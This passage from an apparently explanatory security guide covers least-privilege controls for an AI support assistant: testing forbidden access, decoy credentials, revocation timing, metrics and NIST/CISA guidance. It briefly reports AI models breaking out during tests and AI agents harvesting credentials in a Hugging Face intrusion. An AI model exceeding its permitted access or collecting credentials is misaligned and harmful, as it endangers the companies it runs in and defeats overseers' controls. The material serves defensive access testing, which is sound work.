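For the fully separated support assistant, the calculation gives 8 pairs. If the test finds 9, the access graph is missing an edge. If it finds 7, a role may be too narrow, or the test program may have failed.

A script tests only the routes its author thought of, so people or AI systems should look for others as well. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends having both people and AI systems attack controls before relying on them. It limits AI systems to tests where straying outside the task couldn't harm critical systems. This condition seems sensible after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during tests.

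### Planting decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a password or key that opens nothing and no program uses. The company plants it where an intruder would look, such as in the training job's environment variables or the secret store. Any attempt to use it triggers an alarm. The malicious LiteLLM versions and the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion both collected credentials in bulk from such places.

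Suppose an intruder finds one useful credential and d decoys that look just like it, and tries them in random order. The chance of trying at least one decoy before the useful credential is

d / (d + 1)

which is 50% with one decoy and 75% with three. An automated intruder may try all of them within a second. The alarm is then almost certain, but it arrives too late to prevent the first use of the real credential.

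The reviewer should set off a decoy without warning, preferably on a weekend, and measure how long it takes a person to respond. Hugging Face's tools detected the intrusion but didn't page anyone. A decoy won't detect an intruder who stays within the permissions of the component they already control.

### Trying forbidden actions at every change

The first table of the support assistant's access shows which access attempts should fail. With four components, six stores, and reading and writing counted separately, there are 4 × 6 × 2 = 48 combinations. The components need 11 of these, so the platform should refuse the other 37. A program can test all 48 in a few minutes and block any change to a role, network rule or application that alters a result.

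The test should include the 11 permitted actions to show that the test program itself works. If the network is down, all 37 forbidden actions fail, and a test of those alone would appear to pass. The program should also check that each refusal came from the control it is testing.

Other forbidden actions don't fit the grid of stores, and each needs its own test:

- The training job tries to start a second job under the inference role.
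- The inference service asks for an order with another customer's token.
- A program in the experimental account presents its token to a production service.
- The agent requests a refund larger than the price paid.

A provider can widen access even when the company changes nothing, as Google did with its old Maps keys. Running the tests every night, rather than only after the company's own changes, would catch this too.

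### Timing revocation

To measure how long revocation takes, a test program tries a credential once a second at every service that accepts it. The engineer on call then receives a message that the credential has leaked. The revocation time is the interval between that message and the moment the last service refuses the credential.

Suppose a responder takes four minutes to find out whose credential it is and one minute to revoke it. Most services refuse it at once, but one checks the token's signature itself and accepts it for another 11 minutes, until it expires. It therefore takes 16 minutes for every service to refuse the credential. The average across services would be much shorter, but it would be misleading because an intruder needs only one service that still accepts the credential.

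This measures the response to a known leak, and finding an intruder usually takes longer. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that detection and response took 15 hours on average in a survey of 600 chief information security officers by the security company Trellix. An intruder acting once every 11 seconds, as the Hugging Face agents did on their busiest day, could make about 4,900 attempts in that time.

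### Measures to record

The figures in this table come from the example.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Support assistant | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions used | Permissions used ÷ permissions granted | Dataset worker: 4 of 8 before trimming, 4 of 4 after | An intruder's activity counts as use |
| Reach | Component-store pairs that the test could reach | 8 | Public data counts as much as customer records |
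| Wrongful refusals | Legitimate requests that the platform refused | 1, the January deletion | People may stop reporting them |
| Decoy response | Minutes from use of a decoy to a person's response | Not yet tested | Staff may expect the test |
| Revocation | Minutes from the warning to the last accepted request | 16 | One credential may not represent the others |

A company should track wrongful refusals alongside the first two measures, because it can improve both of those by removing permissions that people need. The policy that gave the dataset worker a score of 4 of 4 also broke a promise to customers.

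Reach totals can be compared only if the list of components stays the same. For example, giving the deletion job its own role adds a fifth component with access to one store, so the total rises from 8 to 9 even though the system has become safer.

### What official guidance asks of a reviewer

AC-6, the least-privilege control in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls, limits users, and programs acting for them, to the access that their assigned tasks require. An addition, AC-6(7), calls for regular reviews of privileges and the removal of those that people no longer need. A reviewer can therefore ask for the date of the last review and a list of what it removed. Each organisation chooses how often to hold these reviews. AWS suggests every quarter for agents, while the EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets a minimum of every six months for access to unreleased weights.

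NIST is also writing overlays for AI. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a set of controls adapted from a standard baseline. NIST's draft outline (2026) extends AC-6 to models, pipelines and AI agents. It suggests that organisations consider separate identities for training pipelines, inference services and monitoring agents, and restrict each service account to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. The support assistant's four roles would fit this approach well.

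However, the outline covers predictive AI, such as a system that forecasts machine failures or screens job applicants. NIST planned further volumes on generative AI and agents. It intended to publish a full draft of the predictive volume by June 2026, but in October its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered the January outline. The page's new title follows a September 29 executive order that requires US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

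The latest joint guidance on agents, the *Key Practices* from NIST, NSA and CISA, appeared in October 2026. Its ten practices mainly address organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. A reviewer could turn several of them into requests:

- a record of what each agent can access and why its task needs it
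- the list of network destinations the agent may contact
- a demonstration that staff can quickly block or stop the agent
- the results of drills and of attacks on the controls
- an assessment by independent outsiders

Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too much on a few small research organisations for independent testing and too little on established security firms.

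The earlier guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners is stricter, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) repeats that advice. Reading customers' orders and issuing refunds would probably not qualify, even for an agent with narrow permissions.

CISA issued an alert on November 30 after responding to many intrusions in which attackers used AI agents. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the agency urges organisations to check that accounts, roles and processes have only the permissions they need. It notes that these agents use familiar techniques but try a wider variety of routes.

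Very little of this is binding on a private company.

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| AC-6 in SP 800-53 | US federal agencies must apply it, or justify an exception, on systems they rate as moderate or high impact. For others it is advice. |
| NIST's draft AI overlays | Draft advice |
| Joint guidance on agents from six agencies, May 2026 | Advice |
| *Key Practices*, October 2026 | Voluntary |
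| CISA's alert, November 2026 | Advice. The directive on security updates that it cites binds federal civilian agencies. |

A private company can still bind its suppliers to these requirements by contract. A business that buys the support assistant from an outside developer could require a quarterly access review, the results of the 48 tests after each change, and revocation within a fixed number of minutes.
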